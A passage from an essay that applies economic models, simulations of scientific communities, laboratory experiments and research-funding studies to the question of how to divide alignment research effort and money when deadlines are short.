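| 1.2 to 4.7 years | Search, then work on the first idea for the last 1.2 years |
| More than 4.7 years | Work on the first idea, then search, then return to the first idea |

With six years, the person should spend about three months on the first idea, search for up to four years and eight months, and return to the first idea for roughly the last year. With three years, they should skip the early work on the first idea and start searching on the first day. With one year, they should not search at all. A shorter deadline can therefore bring exploration forward, as long as it leaves enough time to use what the person finds.

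Early work on the first idea is a gamble to save effort. In a version of the model where the alternative is certain to work given enough time, Carnehl and Schneider prove that postponing this work until after the search always raises the chance of a solution by the deadline. They use this to explain why entrepreneurs launch products before learning what customers want. An investor might set a deadline shorter than necessary to discourage such early work. Greater confidence in the first idea can lower the chance of success because it encourages more of this early work.

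In alignment, having a solution in time matters far more than saving effort. At face value, then, the model supports looking for alternatives first, unless the deadline is too close for anyone to develop what they find.

But the search in this model is unrealistically reliable. It progresses at a known average rate, and everyone recognises a solution when it arrives. In practice, nobody knows how often a search for new alignment directions turns up a good one, and a team could stop searching because it wrongly believes its first idea has worked. The model also has only one person, whose time is equally productive however they spend it. A field of several hundred researchers can improve current methods and look for new ones at the same time, and probably should, since the hundredth person on either task adds less than the first.

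### Bad approaches and hard problems

An approach that hasn't worked yet may be flawed, or the problem may be hard and the approach may need more time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can't tell which. The researcher spends resources to come up with each new approach and divides a fixed amount of effort among the approaches found so far. Flawed approaches never work, and valid ones produce a solution sooner if the problem is easy. The model has no fixed deadline, but the researcher discounts future success at a constant rate, which creates time pressure.

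If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach the same amount of effort and then abandon it for good. If the researcher doesn't know, the best policy includes returning to old approaches.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach produces solutions at twice the rate if the problem is easy. The researcher works on one approach for 1.06 units of time, then on a second for the same time. The two failures raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 69%. The first approach's chance of being valid falls to 41% while the researcher works on it, then recovers to 43% during the work on the second, because failure is weaker evidence against an approach if the problem is hard. The researcher therefore returns to the first approach and briefly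 splits effort between the two before starting a third.

Under the best policy, the researcher continues to alternate in this way, putting more effort into every existing approach before adding each new one. The researcher always eventually adds another approach if a hard problem is still solvable, but stops after a finite number if a hard problem is impossible.

Alignment researchers face the same ambiguity. Slow progress with current methods could mean that the methods are wrong and the field needs new ones, or that alignment is hard, in which case new methods would be slow too and some old ones deserve another try. Wu's result is a good argument against treating abandoned directions as closed. However, the model allows a return to an old direction without any loss, whereas an alignment team that has broken up and lost its code can't continue where it left off.

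More time pressure can either shorten or lengthen how long the researcher should stay with an approach. When the difficulty is known, a very patient researcher stays for a long time because hurrying gains little. Slightly more pressure makes it better to move on sooner, but under heavy pressure it is better to stay longer again and put off the mental effort of another new idea. Wu notes that in a related model by Sadler, where a new approach takes time instead of mental effort, more pressure always means staying longer with each one. Sadler's model may be closer to the truth for alignment, since new directions take a lot of time to set up. It suggests trying fewer directions for longer when timelines are short.

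Wu then adds an investor who pays the researcher a share of the value of any success but can't see how the researcher divides the work. Both want a solution as soon as possible, but the researcher alone bears the cost of coming up with new approaches and gets only part of the reward. The researcher therefore searches too narrowly, starting fewer approaches and working longer on each than would be best for the two of them together. Offering a larger share would broaden the search but leave less for the investor, who never finds it worthwhile to correct the problem completely.

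This seems likely to apply to alignment. Researchers who change direction must learn new methods, may go a year without publishing, and give up the work that made their reputation, while the benefits of a solution would go to everyone. A funder that only supports the projects researchers propose should expect too few new directions. It could offer grants that compensate researchers for switching, which the investor in Wu's model can't do.

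The only feedback in Wu's model is an unmistakable success. Alignment researchers get much more feedback along the way, such as a partly successful experiment or an objection that seems fatal, which should help them tell bad approaches from slow ones. They also get apparent successes that later turn out to be wrong, which the model leaves out.

### Starting many directions and dropping most

Partial results are central to Nelson's argument for parallel development. Development usually gets more expensive as it goes on, so a funder can afford to try several approaches in the early stages, use the partial results to pick the best one, and pay for the later stages of only that one.

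In Nelson's 1961 fighter aircraft example, as Scherer recounts it, the best number of prototypes is three if each month of delay costs $1 million. Going from two prototypes to three adds about $3 million to the expected cost but saves about four months. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". DuPont also tested several candidates in parallel in its search for the material that became nylon, synthesising 81 compounds in 1934 and taking five of them into further experiments.

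The argument depends on learning a lot from the early stages, a condition Nelson had already set in the 1959 memo. When a project gives no useful information until it succeeds or fails, the best schedule can be very different. In a 1966 paper, Scherer considered projects that each have a 5% chance of success, and a funder who wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule runs 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17, because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary. Scherer's funder therefore runs more projects as time runs out, whereas Nelson's narrows down from a broad start. Scherer's schedule only works if a project can be finished within one period, so it wouldn't suit research directions that need years of serial time.

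Whether pilots are worth running depends on how much a funder of alignment research learns from them. The staged plan funds thirty six-month pilots and then fully funds three teams. If each direction has a 10% chance of being sound and the funder learns nothing from the pilots, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three teams has a sound direction. If sound directions pass the pilot 80% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time, choosing three from those that pass raises the chance to 67%. That increase is surely worth the $6 million and six months that the pilots take. But if there is an even chance that results on today's models are uninformative about later ones, the figure drops to 47%.

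Computer scientists use an algorithm called successive halving, which starts many candidates and drops most of them, to choose the settings for training a machine learning model, since they can't know in advance which settings will work best. *HyperSched* (Liaw, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2020) describes a case with 81 candidate settings. Each candidate first gets 1 unit of computing. The best 27 then get 3 units each, the best 9 get 9 each, the best 3 get 27 each, and the winner gets 81, so every round uses 81 units in total. Despite its name, the algorithm keeps a third of the candidates each time in this case.

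A funder that divided $30 million into four equal rounds could apply the same rule. It would start 27 directions with about $280,000 each, continue nine with about $830,000 each and three with $2.5 million each, and give the last one $7.5 million. If the program ran for three years, each round would last nine months.

Successive halving is good at finding the best candidate, but it doesn't guarantee that the candidate is fully trained when the deadline arrives. One popular version keeps adding new candidates until the end, when they have almost no chance of catching up. Liaw and colleagues designed HyperSched, which stops adding candidates as the deadline approaches and moves the freed processors to the leaders. In their tests, this improved the final model's accuracy by up to 10% compared with the version that ignores the deadline.

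Alignment funders could easily copy that last feature by refusing to start directions that can't finish in time. The rest of the method requires that every candidate be scored on the same scale and that the rankings become more reliable as training goes on, conditions that alignment research often lacks. After nine months, a team studying the internal workings of models and a team developing a mathematical theory have no common score. A theory that needs four years of serial work would probably look worst in every round until the funder dropped it. Extra processors also speed up a training run, at least up to a point, but extra researchers may not speed up work on a theory.

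*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* describes a less mechanical strategy, in which a manager keeps two or more approaches going until the choice between them is clear. This gives approaches that start slowly a better chance, but if the evidence never becomes clear, the manager will still be funding all of them when the deadline arrives.

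## Simulated research communities and laboratory experiments

The models so far have a single decision maker, but alignment researchers choose their own directions, usually after seeing what colleagues are doing and how well it is going. Philosophers of science have studied how well a community does when its members choose this way, first with equations and later with computer simulations. Psychologists have watched people make similar choices on a small scale in laboratory experiments.

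### Why the best method shouldn't get everyone

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists choosing between two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. They all agree which method is more promising, so they all use it. If it is the wrong one, the community fails, even though every chemist chose sensibly.

In Kitcher's simplest model, n researchers using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how much each researcher adds. At most one of the two methods can work. If N researchers are available, the best number to put on the better method is

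(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 researchers, the better method has p = 0.6, the weaker one has p = 0.3, and k is 0.05. The best split is 57 researchers on the better method and 43 on the weaker one, which gives an 83% chance of success. Putting all 100 on the better method gives 60%.

A deadline changes the best split a lot. If it cuts each researcher's contribution to a quarter of what it was, the best split becomes 78 and 22, which gives a 45% chance of success, compared with 43% for putting everyone on the better method. If it cuts contributions to less than about a seventh, everyone should work on the better method. The deadline mattered less in the earlier models of a one-off division because all the directions were equally promising. When one direction is clearly better, a field with little time should lean towards it. But the formula depends on k multiplied by N, so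 enough extra people or AI labour would make dividing the researchers worthwhile again.

Kitcher then supposed that the chemists only want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As a method gets crowded, each user's chance of winning falls, and some switch. Nobody gains by switching once 72 researchers are on the better method and 28 on the weaker one. This split gives an 81% chance of success, which is nearly as high as the best possible split gives and far higher than when the chemists simply chose the most promising method. It still puts somewhat too many researchers on the better method, which fits Dasgupta and Maskin's finding that competing teams choose projects that are too similar.

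Michael Strevens made a related argument in 2003 about the priority rule, the custom of giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Under this rule, a scientist who expects many rivals has a reason to try something else, and the community benefits from the variety.

The pursuit of credit can also keep researchers on the same method. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method makes little progress until enough people work on it. A lone researcher who leaves the popular method achieves almost nothing, so nobody leaves, even when the community would do better if twenty people left together. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to another method. In alignment, a funder or a research lead with a team could do the same.

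The argument also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. An alignment researcher can get a good job and many citations years before anyone knows whether their method works on systems more capable than people. If credit goes to work that colleagues already admire, competition for it could concentrate researchers on the same approaches instead of spreading them across different ones.

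Kitcher also considered two rival theories, one slightly more likely to be true. Dividing scientists between them gives the community a chance to find out which is right, but leaves its knowledge less developed than if everyone had worked on the true theory from the start. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and a true theory has a 50% chance of overcoming its current problems, dividing is better when settling the question this way has more than 40% of the value of everyone having backed the right theory. A close deadline favours backing the more likely theory, because it lowers the chance that either theory overcomes its problems in time and reduces the value of late knowledge, which developers have to act on immediately.

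### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who, unlike Kitcher's chemists, don't already know how promising each method is and have to find out. The landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 squares, each standing for one approach to a research topic. Similar approaches are next to each other, and the height of a square represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. The scientists start at random places on the flat part and move one square at a time.

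The scientists follow one of three rules. Controls climb hills and ignore everyone else. Followers prefer neighbouring squares that someone has already visited, if those squares are higher. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

In the original results, ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in an average of 80 moves. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers did so in only 12% of runs. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of worthwhile approaches explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks had led followers out of dead ends. Since unusual research is probably more expensive, they concluded that the ideal community has many followers and a few mavericks.

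Much of this came from mistakes in the program. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the code and found that a follower would move to a visited square of equal height, although the published rule required a higher one. A follower alone on the flat part therefore moved back and forth between two squares forever. The controls had a separate fault and stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. Ten scientists wandering at random until they reached a hill took a median of 141 moves to find both peaks, compared with 2,553 for the ten controls.

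With the errors fixed, communities of 100 scientists performed as follows.

| Rule | Median moves to find both peaks | Worthwhile approaches explored after 200 moves | After 500 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 41 | 67% | 74% |
| Followers | 52 | 23% | 23% |
| Mavericks | 54 | 37% | 37% |

The controls, who pay no attention to anyone, now do best on every measure. Mavericks still explore more than followers but are no faster at finding the peaks, which probably matters most if alignment needs one method that works. Mavericks also no longer help followers explore. A hundred followers explore 23% of the worthwhile approaches by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks join them, so all of the improvement in the combined group comes from what the mavericks find.

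The simulation also makes research unrealistically easy, because every visit to a square is free and reveals its true value. Alexander and colleagues pointed out that if scientists sometimes misjudged a square, mavericks could do badly, because they would avoid a good approach that someone had tried and wrongly dismissed. That is a serious possibility in alignment, where an approach may fail on a small model but work on a larger one.

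### Can others reach what the explorers find?

Even in the original simulation, a community made up entirely of mavericks did better than any mixture. In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma (2015) thought this was because followers wasted time repeating other people's work, and because nobody could see or move further than one square. Thoma replaced the two types with explorers, who look for approaches far from everyone else's, and extractors, who look for an untried approach close to someone else's best discovery. Both types avoid repeating work when they can.

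When scientists could move only one square, explorers alone were still better for most of the run. When they could see and move three squares or more, mixed communities did best, followed by extractors alone and then explorers alone. With a range of ten squares, extractors found more than four times as much value per move as explorers, but they needed some explorers to show them where to look. Mixing also made the outcome more predictable. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation in the share of value found was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for a community with 40% explorers.

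Progress was slower when scientists could move anywhere on the grid than when they had a range of ten, apparently because the extractors rushed to the higher hill and neglected the lower one.

Thoma's model gives a plausible reason to want some researchers to start new directions and others to develop them. That reason depends on the second group being able to learn about a new direction and join it quickly. A researcher who can run experiments on language models may be able to move to another kind of experiment in weeks, but would probably need years to contribute to a mathematical theory of agents.

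The results also depend on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues also simulated scientists who hold up to 96 beliefs, where the value of one belief can depend on which others a scientist holds. Copying a colleague's successful change made almost no difference to how well the community eventually did if these dependencies were random, but if they followed a regular pattern, it sped up progress about fourfold in one typical case, from an average of 995 steps to 253. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the landscape model and found that diversity and learning from others helped only when the problem was difficult enough. Alignment is probably difficult enough, but nobody knows how regular its landscape is. A training method that works for one company may fail for another whose models differ in some way that seemed irrelevant.

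### Slower news and stubborn researchers

A community can also lose variety because its members talk to each other too much. In a model that Zollman (2007) adapted from economics, scientists repeatedly choose between methods and see some of their colleagues' results. They always use the method that currently looks best to them, and they get no new evidence about a method unless someone uses it.

A later version compares three ways of connecting the scientists. In a ring, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, one central scientist also exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, all scientists see each other's results. The two methods succeed 50% and 49.9% of the time. Each scientist runs 1,000 trials per round for 10,000 rounds.

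The ring was the most likely to settle on the better method, and the complete network the least likely. In a complete network, an unlucky run of results with the better method can persuade everyone to abandon it at once, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a ring, bad results spread slowly, so some scientists are still using the better method when its results improve.

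Stubbornness can have the same effect. When the scientists started with very strong opinions, they kept testing both methods for a long time no matter how much they heard, and the complete network became the best of the three. Stubborn scientists in a ring did badly because they received too little evidence to change their minds before the run ended. The community needs to stay varied long enough to test both methods and then settle on one.

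The history of stomach ulcers is the usual example. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea around 1980 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. Historians disagree about whether the wide circulation of Palmer's study caused the delay.

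*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examined the model and found that sparse networks, in which researchers share results with fewer colleagues, help only when the better method is especially hard to identify. The settings above are an extreme case, because a community that chooses the wrong method loses only one success in a thousand trials. If one alignment method were much safer than another, the evidence would usually be clearer, and hiding results from colleagues would mostly waste time.

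### Stopping the run early

Many of these simulations ran until the community had more or less finished. People with short timelines care about which community is ahead when a run stops early, and that can be a different community from the one ahead at the end.

In Thoma's model with one-square moves, groups of 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value after 50 rounds, while an even mixture of explorers and extractors had found 8%. The mixture moved slightly ahead only after 300 rounds, when the groups had already found about 90% of the value. But with a range of ten squares, the mixture was ahead at 50, 100 and 150 rounds. A deadline therefore hurts a mixture of explorers and extractors mainly when following up a new idea takes a long time.

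In Zollman's model, the communities most likely to reach the right answer also took longer to reach it. If only a few years remain, a field could easily run out of time while its members still disagree. That is less of a problem if someone else makes the final choice. Suppose five alignment teams work separately for two years, and a developer then compares their results. The teams keep testing different methods because they don't influence each other, and the developer doesn't have to wait for them to agree.

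Research communities can also preserve variety without slowing the spread of information. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* groups many mechanisms that help teams, from people's reluctance to change their minds to noisy communication and sparse networks. Some widen the range of solutions a group considers, and others slow the spread of information. An alignment funder with little time should prefer the first kind. For example, it could pay two teams to continue with an unpopular direction for a year while everyone publishes as usual.

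### Choosing apricot suppliers

Simulated scientists follow whatever rule the programmer gives them, so studying how people behave is also useful. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues (2022) tested people on the one-off sampling problem that Moreno-Bote and colleagues had solved mathematically. Each player wanted good apricots and faced 10 or 32 suppliers of unknown quality. The player received some coins, each of which bought one sample apricot from a supplier of the player's choice. The player learned which samples were good only after spending every coin, and then bought 100 apricots from one of the sampled suppliers.

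The suppliers' apricots were good 25% of the time on average in the poor environment, 50% in the neutral one and 75% in the rich one. The study used four designs with 126 people in total.

| Environments each person played | People | Coins per round | Suppliers | Rounds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 18 | 2 to 10 | 10 | 216 |
| One | 45 | 2 to 10 | 10 | 72 |
| All three | 18 | 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | 32 | 120 |
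| One | 45 | 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | 32 | 40 |

With two or three coins, people tested almost as many suppliers as they had coins. With the largest budgets, they tested only about 40% as many suppliers as they had coins. This broadly matches the mathematically optimal plan, although people changed strategy more gradually than was optimal.

Vidal and colleagues summarised each person's behaviour with an exponent. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the coins doubles the number of suppliers tested, while an exponent of 0.5 means that it raises the number by about 40%. The best exponents here are higher than the square-root rule's 0.5 because they also cover small budgets, where testing each supplier once is often best.

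| Environment | Best exponent | People's average exponent | Shortfall in good apricots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.877 | 0.795 | 8.7% |
| Neutral | 0.732 | 0.705 | 2.6% |
| Rich | 0.612 | 0.688 | 2.4% |

(The shortfall is for rounds in which the best plan tests fewer suppliers than there are coins.)

People searched too narrowly when good suppliers were rare and too broadly when they were common. If one coin tests one supplier, the exponents imply that a player with 32 coins should test about 21 suppliers in the poor environment, while people tested about 16. In the rich environment, the player should test about 8, and people tested about 11. The gap in the neutral environment was small enough to be due to chance. People seem to have adjusted to the environment, but too little, as if they expected every environment to be closer to average than it was.

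They also tended to give every supplier they tested the same number of coins, although an uneven division was usually better. This did little harm in the rich environment, where most suppliers were good anyway, but mistakes did more harm in the poor one.

Players who had just left a poor environment searched too broadly in the next one, and players who had just left a rich environment searched too narrowly. Practice brought people closer to the best plan in the poor and rich environments, but the previous environment still affected their search in the second half of the new one.

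If few alignment directions could work, researchers may therefore be inclined to try too few directions. The risk could be greater for people from a part of machine learning where most reasonable ideas bring some improvement, because they are used to a rich environment. This is speculative, because the players were choosing between imaginary fruit suppliers, whereas researchers can discuss their choices for months. There was also no detectable effect of richness in one of the four designs, which had large budgets and gave each person a single environment, though that design had little power to detect an effect.

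### Horizons and groups in the laboratory

The apricot experiment varied how many coins people had, not how much time was left. In the horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, players choose between two slot machines. After four plays chosen by the experimenters, they get either one free choice or six. People with six choices left are more willing to try the machine they know less about, and they also choose more randomly. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* cites several experiments in which longer horizons lead to more exploration.

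Exploring less near a deadline is usually sound when every payoff counts, as in this task. The task doesn't show whether people would keep exploring longer if only the final method mattered.

In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested how communication affects group performance. Groups of 16 searched a map for oil over 15 rounds, and each player could see the results of three others. The groups differed in who was connected to whom, which determined how quickly news of a good location could reach everyone. Groups did better when news travelled quickly, even though the map had features that should have favoured slow communication.

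This is evidence against restricting communication to preserve variety, at least when the search is short. A player who copied a good location could start collecting from it in the next round, and players could still explore around it. The result doesn't rule out the failure in Zollman's model, where misleading evidence leads a community to abandon a good method, since drilling on the map gave players a reliable score.

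These experiments are hard to apply to alignment mainly because their feedback was so reliable. Players learned within minutes how good their choice was, in points or apricots, and did not have to spend two years turning a promising location into a working oil well. A more informative experiment would give teams several weeks, make early results only loosely related to final ones, and charge teams for switching. Researchers could then vary the deadline to test whether teams drop their alternatives too early.

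## Studies of research funding and of how discoveries arise

Governments and charities have chosen between many small grants and a few large ones for decades, and the scientists they funded have left a large record of papers and citations. These were real projects that took years, which makes them better evidence than the examples of apricots and slot machines. But hardly any of them faced a deadline, and funders picked who got the money instead of assigning it at random.

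### Many small grants or a few large ones

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 researchers at Canadian universities who held grants from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They compared the size of each researcher's grants over four years with their publications from 2003 to 2006 and how often others had cited those papers by 2012.

They assumed that a researcher's impact I depends on funding F according to

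I = aF^b

A funder who wants the most total impact should concentrate its money if b is above 1, because doubling a grant then more than doubles its results, and spread it if b is below 1. The study estimated b separately for three fields and four measures of impact. Based on those estimates, a grant twice as large came with the following increases:

| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
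|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Total citations | 69% | 120% | 66% |
| Citations to the most cited paper | 48% | 73% | 49% |
| Number of highly cited papers | 16% | 16% | 35% |

A figure below 100% means larger grants achieved less per dollar. Only the figure for total citations in chemistry is above 100%, and chance could explain how far each of the three figures for total citations is from 100%. The evidence for diminishing returns is much clearer for highly cited papers.

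A funder hoping for one breakthrough cares about the best result, so Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher on a large grant with two researchers on half as much each. The best paper from the large grant had, on average, 14% fewer citations than the best paper from the pair. The pair also produced 20% more highly cited papers. Researchers differed so much, for reasons unrelated to money, that adding a second researcher helped more than doubling one researcher's grant. Grant size explained at most 28% of the variation in impact.

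It's hard to know how much of this the grants caused. Reviewers presumably gave more money to researchers they expected to do well, which would make large grants look more useful than they are. Correcting for that would strengthen the case for small grants.

Money from other sources could bias the result in the opposite direction. Suppose everyone in the study also had $50,000 from elsewhere, and output was proportional to total funding. Doubling a $25,000 grant would then raise a researcher's total from $75,000 to $100,000, so output would rise by only a third, which would look like steeply diminishing returns. Fortin and Currie argued that unrecorded money would change their conclusion only if it went mainly to people with small grants, but in this example it biases the result even though everyone has the same amount.

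They also found that researchers whose grants grew over the following four years did not become more productive on average. This is better evidence because it compares researchers with their earlier selves. The comparison could still miss a real benefit if the council raised grants after unusually good years, since output would tend to fall afterwards anyway.

Most studies of other funders found something similar. In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019) reviewed 92 of the 3,567 publications they screened. Nineteen compared grant size with scientific performance, usually measured in papers or citations. In 17 of those, larger grants were associated with worse performance, no better performance, or gains that levelled off above some size. The other two found that larger grants were associated with better performance, but didn't check whether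 the gains levelled off.

The grant size at which gains level off varies widely. In Berg's 2010 analysis of 2,938 grants from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, funding above about $250,000 to $300,000 a year brought only modest improvements, and output fell above about $750,000. Doyle and colleagues studied 1,755 projects at the National Institute of Mental Health and found diminishing returns only above about $4.5 million per project. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large, but that most countries and fields have probably concentrated their money too much. Some of that concentration is accidental, because many agencies apply similar standards of excellence without tracking each other's decisions, so the same people can end up with money from all of them.

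The studies in the review have much the same weaknesses as the Canadian one. Of the 24 that related any kind of funding to performance, ten correlated money with output without adjusting for differences between recipients. Half covered North America.

One study in the review comes closer to showing what a funder gets by funding more proposals. In 2009 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded 458 new grants in the usual way and another 165 with economic stimulus money. The stimulus grants were smaller, with a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million, but produced about as many citations per million dollars. This suggests constant rather than diminishing returns, so broader funding made little difference to what the institute got per dollar.

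### Small grants and new topics

*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) measures growth in the use of subject keywords, because citations may undervalue new ideas. Curators attach these keywords to papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. A keyword counted as "emerging" in a given year if its use was growing faster than that of 95% of keywords. An emerging keyword counted as highly successful if, ten years later, its use had grown at least tenfold and it had appeared in more than 100 papers. "Apoptosis", a form of programmed cell death, counted as highly successful from 1991, eleven years before work on it won a Nobel Prize.

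The study covered 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine that began between 1991 and 2013. Researchers with larger grants used more emerging keywords, but above 5 million yen per project (very roughly $45,000), the number grew more slowly than the funding. The average number of highly successful keywords per researcher stopped rising at 50 million yen and fell above that. Many of the small grants went to people without outstanding records.

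Ohniwa and colleagues calculated value for money in a way that makes small grants look better than they are. They counted everything a grant holder published in the six years after the grant began, including work the person would have done anyway. Suppose every researcher publishes ten papers in that time without a grant, and each million yen adds one more. A grant of 2 million yen then seems to buy six papers per million, and a grant of 50 million yen only 1.2, although the money is equally useful in both cases. They also left out papers by other project members, who are more numerous on large grants.

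In both Canada and Japan, the grants didn't cover the lead researcher's salary, so each extra small grant gave the funder another research lead for free. An alignment funder who backs an independent group usually has to pay its lead too, and may struggle to find one, so funding many groups costs more than these studies suggest.

If alignment research worked like biomedical research in the United States, the thirty projects would look much better than the three. A project with $1 million over three years gets about $333,000 a year, just above the level where Berg's gains became modest. One with $10 million gets $3.3 million a year, more than four times the level where output began to fall. But Berg's laboratories didn't have to train large AI models. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers among the resources that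 justify concentrated funding. A small laboratory can use a telescope that somebody else paid for, and a small alignment team can likewise do a lot if a developer gives it access to a large model. Without that access, the team may face something like the 3-unit threshold in the earlier models, which wouldn't show up in a study of ordinary biology grants.

### Long commitments

How long a grant lasts may matter as much as its size. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied scientists appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity. The institute typically appoints people for five years and renews them at least once. It funds people instead of projects, so an investigator can drop an idea that isn't working without asking permission. If the institute decides to end its support, it keeps paying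 for two more years while the scientist looks for other money.

Most American life scientists depend on funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its standard grant funds a specified project for three to five years and is hard to renew if the work fails.

The comparison group came from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom relied on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues removed four investigators who were too accomplished to have any match and 45 prize winners who were very unlikely to be appointed, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators in career stage, sex, type of laboratory, past NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

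Appointment raised the number of papers investigators published by an estimated 39%. The increase was 55% for papers among the 5% most cited of their year, and 97% for the top 1%. Investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Compared with the prize winners' papers, theirs used newer keywords and overlapped less with their own earlier work.

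The institute looks for exceptional people, so perhaps its investigators would have done just as well on NIH grants. Matching on past publications only partly solves this problem, because the selection panel also read candidates' plans. The extra flops are some evidence against this explanation, since talent alone should have produced fewer bad papers. But Azoulay and colleagues couldn't rule out that the panel was good at spotting scientists who were about to try something risky. They thought it less likely that adventurous scientists had put themselves forward, because universities choose the nominees and can nominate only a few.

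Even if the programme caused the whole difference, the study can't show how much came from longer funding, because investigators also got more money, more freedom and better feedback. They didn't publish more papers per dollar than the NIH-funded scientists. A funder with a fixed budget would have to support fewer people to treat each of them this well, and the study doesn't establish that doing so is worthwhile.

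The timing of the gains is a bigger problem for someone with a three-year horizon. The two groups' output was about the same for three years after the appointments. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, most clearly in highly cited papers. The delay might be shorter in alignment, because work on language models moves faster than work on mice. But a funder who copied the programme and judged it after three years could easily conclude that it had failed.

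The study also suggests a problem with the staged plan's six-month pilots. A team that expects to lose its funding after a bad half-year has a strong incentive to choose a project that will produce something presentable by then. Azoulay and colleagues drew on a theory by Manso, a co-author, which says that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate early failure and reward later success. The funder may even do better by promising in advance not to drop people after a bad start, although it will later wish it could. The Howard Hughes institute seems to follow this advice. A scientist's achievements had no detectable effect on whether it renewed their funding after the first term, but a clear effect after the second.

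A funder with three years can't wait for two five-year terms. It could still close directions that look bad at month six and keep paying the same researchers to join or start another. This gives teams less reason to hide bad results, and it keeps people who have already learned the field. But closing a direction would then save less money, leaving fewer resources for the directions that do well.

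Mario Capecchi's career shows how valuable that freedom can be. In 1980 Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised dropping the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi spent most of the grant on it anyway, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007. People tell this story because the gamble succeeded, and many scientists who ignored their reviewers must have failed. But it shows that a panel can unanimously reject the best idea in an application, so an alignment funder has reason not to trust its own ranking too much.

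### Exploring first, then concentrating

In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) asked whether people do their best work while exploring or while concentrating on one thing. A hot streak is a period in which someone produces several of their most successful works close together. They studied 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors, and measured the success of scientists' work by its citations in the ten years after publication.

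They grouped each scientist's papers into topics according to the references the papers shared, and measured variety with the formula

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

Here n is the number of papers in a period and pᵢ is the share of them on topic i. Ten papers on a single topic score 0, five on each of two topics score 0.3, and ten on ten different topics score 1. To find out what was unusual about hot streaks, the study compared the real careers with copies in which the streak started at a random time.

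In all three professions, people's work was more varied than expected before a hot streak and less varied during it. When scientists concentrated without exploring first, or explored without concentrating afterwards, a hot streak was less likely to begin than in the randomised careers. When they explored and then concentrated, it was 19.2% more likely, a relative increase that would raise a 10% chance to about 12%.

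This looks like support for starting broad and then narrowing, but the discovery may have caused the concentration. A chemist who happens to find something important will naturally write the next several papers about it. If that explains the pattern, researchers who have explored without success wouldn't get a hot streak by concentrating. The pattern also concerns individuals. A field can go from broad to concentrated in another way, if some people explore and others join them when they find something, as in Thoma's model.

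Liu and colleagues also examined which topic scientists concentrated on after exploring several. Scientists were less likely to choose the latest, most cited or most popular topic. A funder who chose among pilots by early citations would therefore often choose differently from the scientists. The scientists had worked on every topic and knew things about each that citation counts don't capture, so it may be worth asking teams which of their own ideas they would continue.

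### Small teams and large ones

Scientists in the study tended to work in unusually small teams before a hot streak and unusually large ones during it. This fits a 2019 result by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, large teams tend to be better at developing existing ideas, while small teams more often disrupt current thinking with new ones.

The 2019 result depends on scoring a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and as developing if they cite both. The rationale is that a new contribution makes its predecessors unnecessary.

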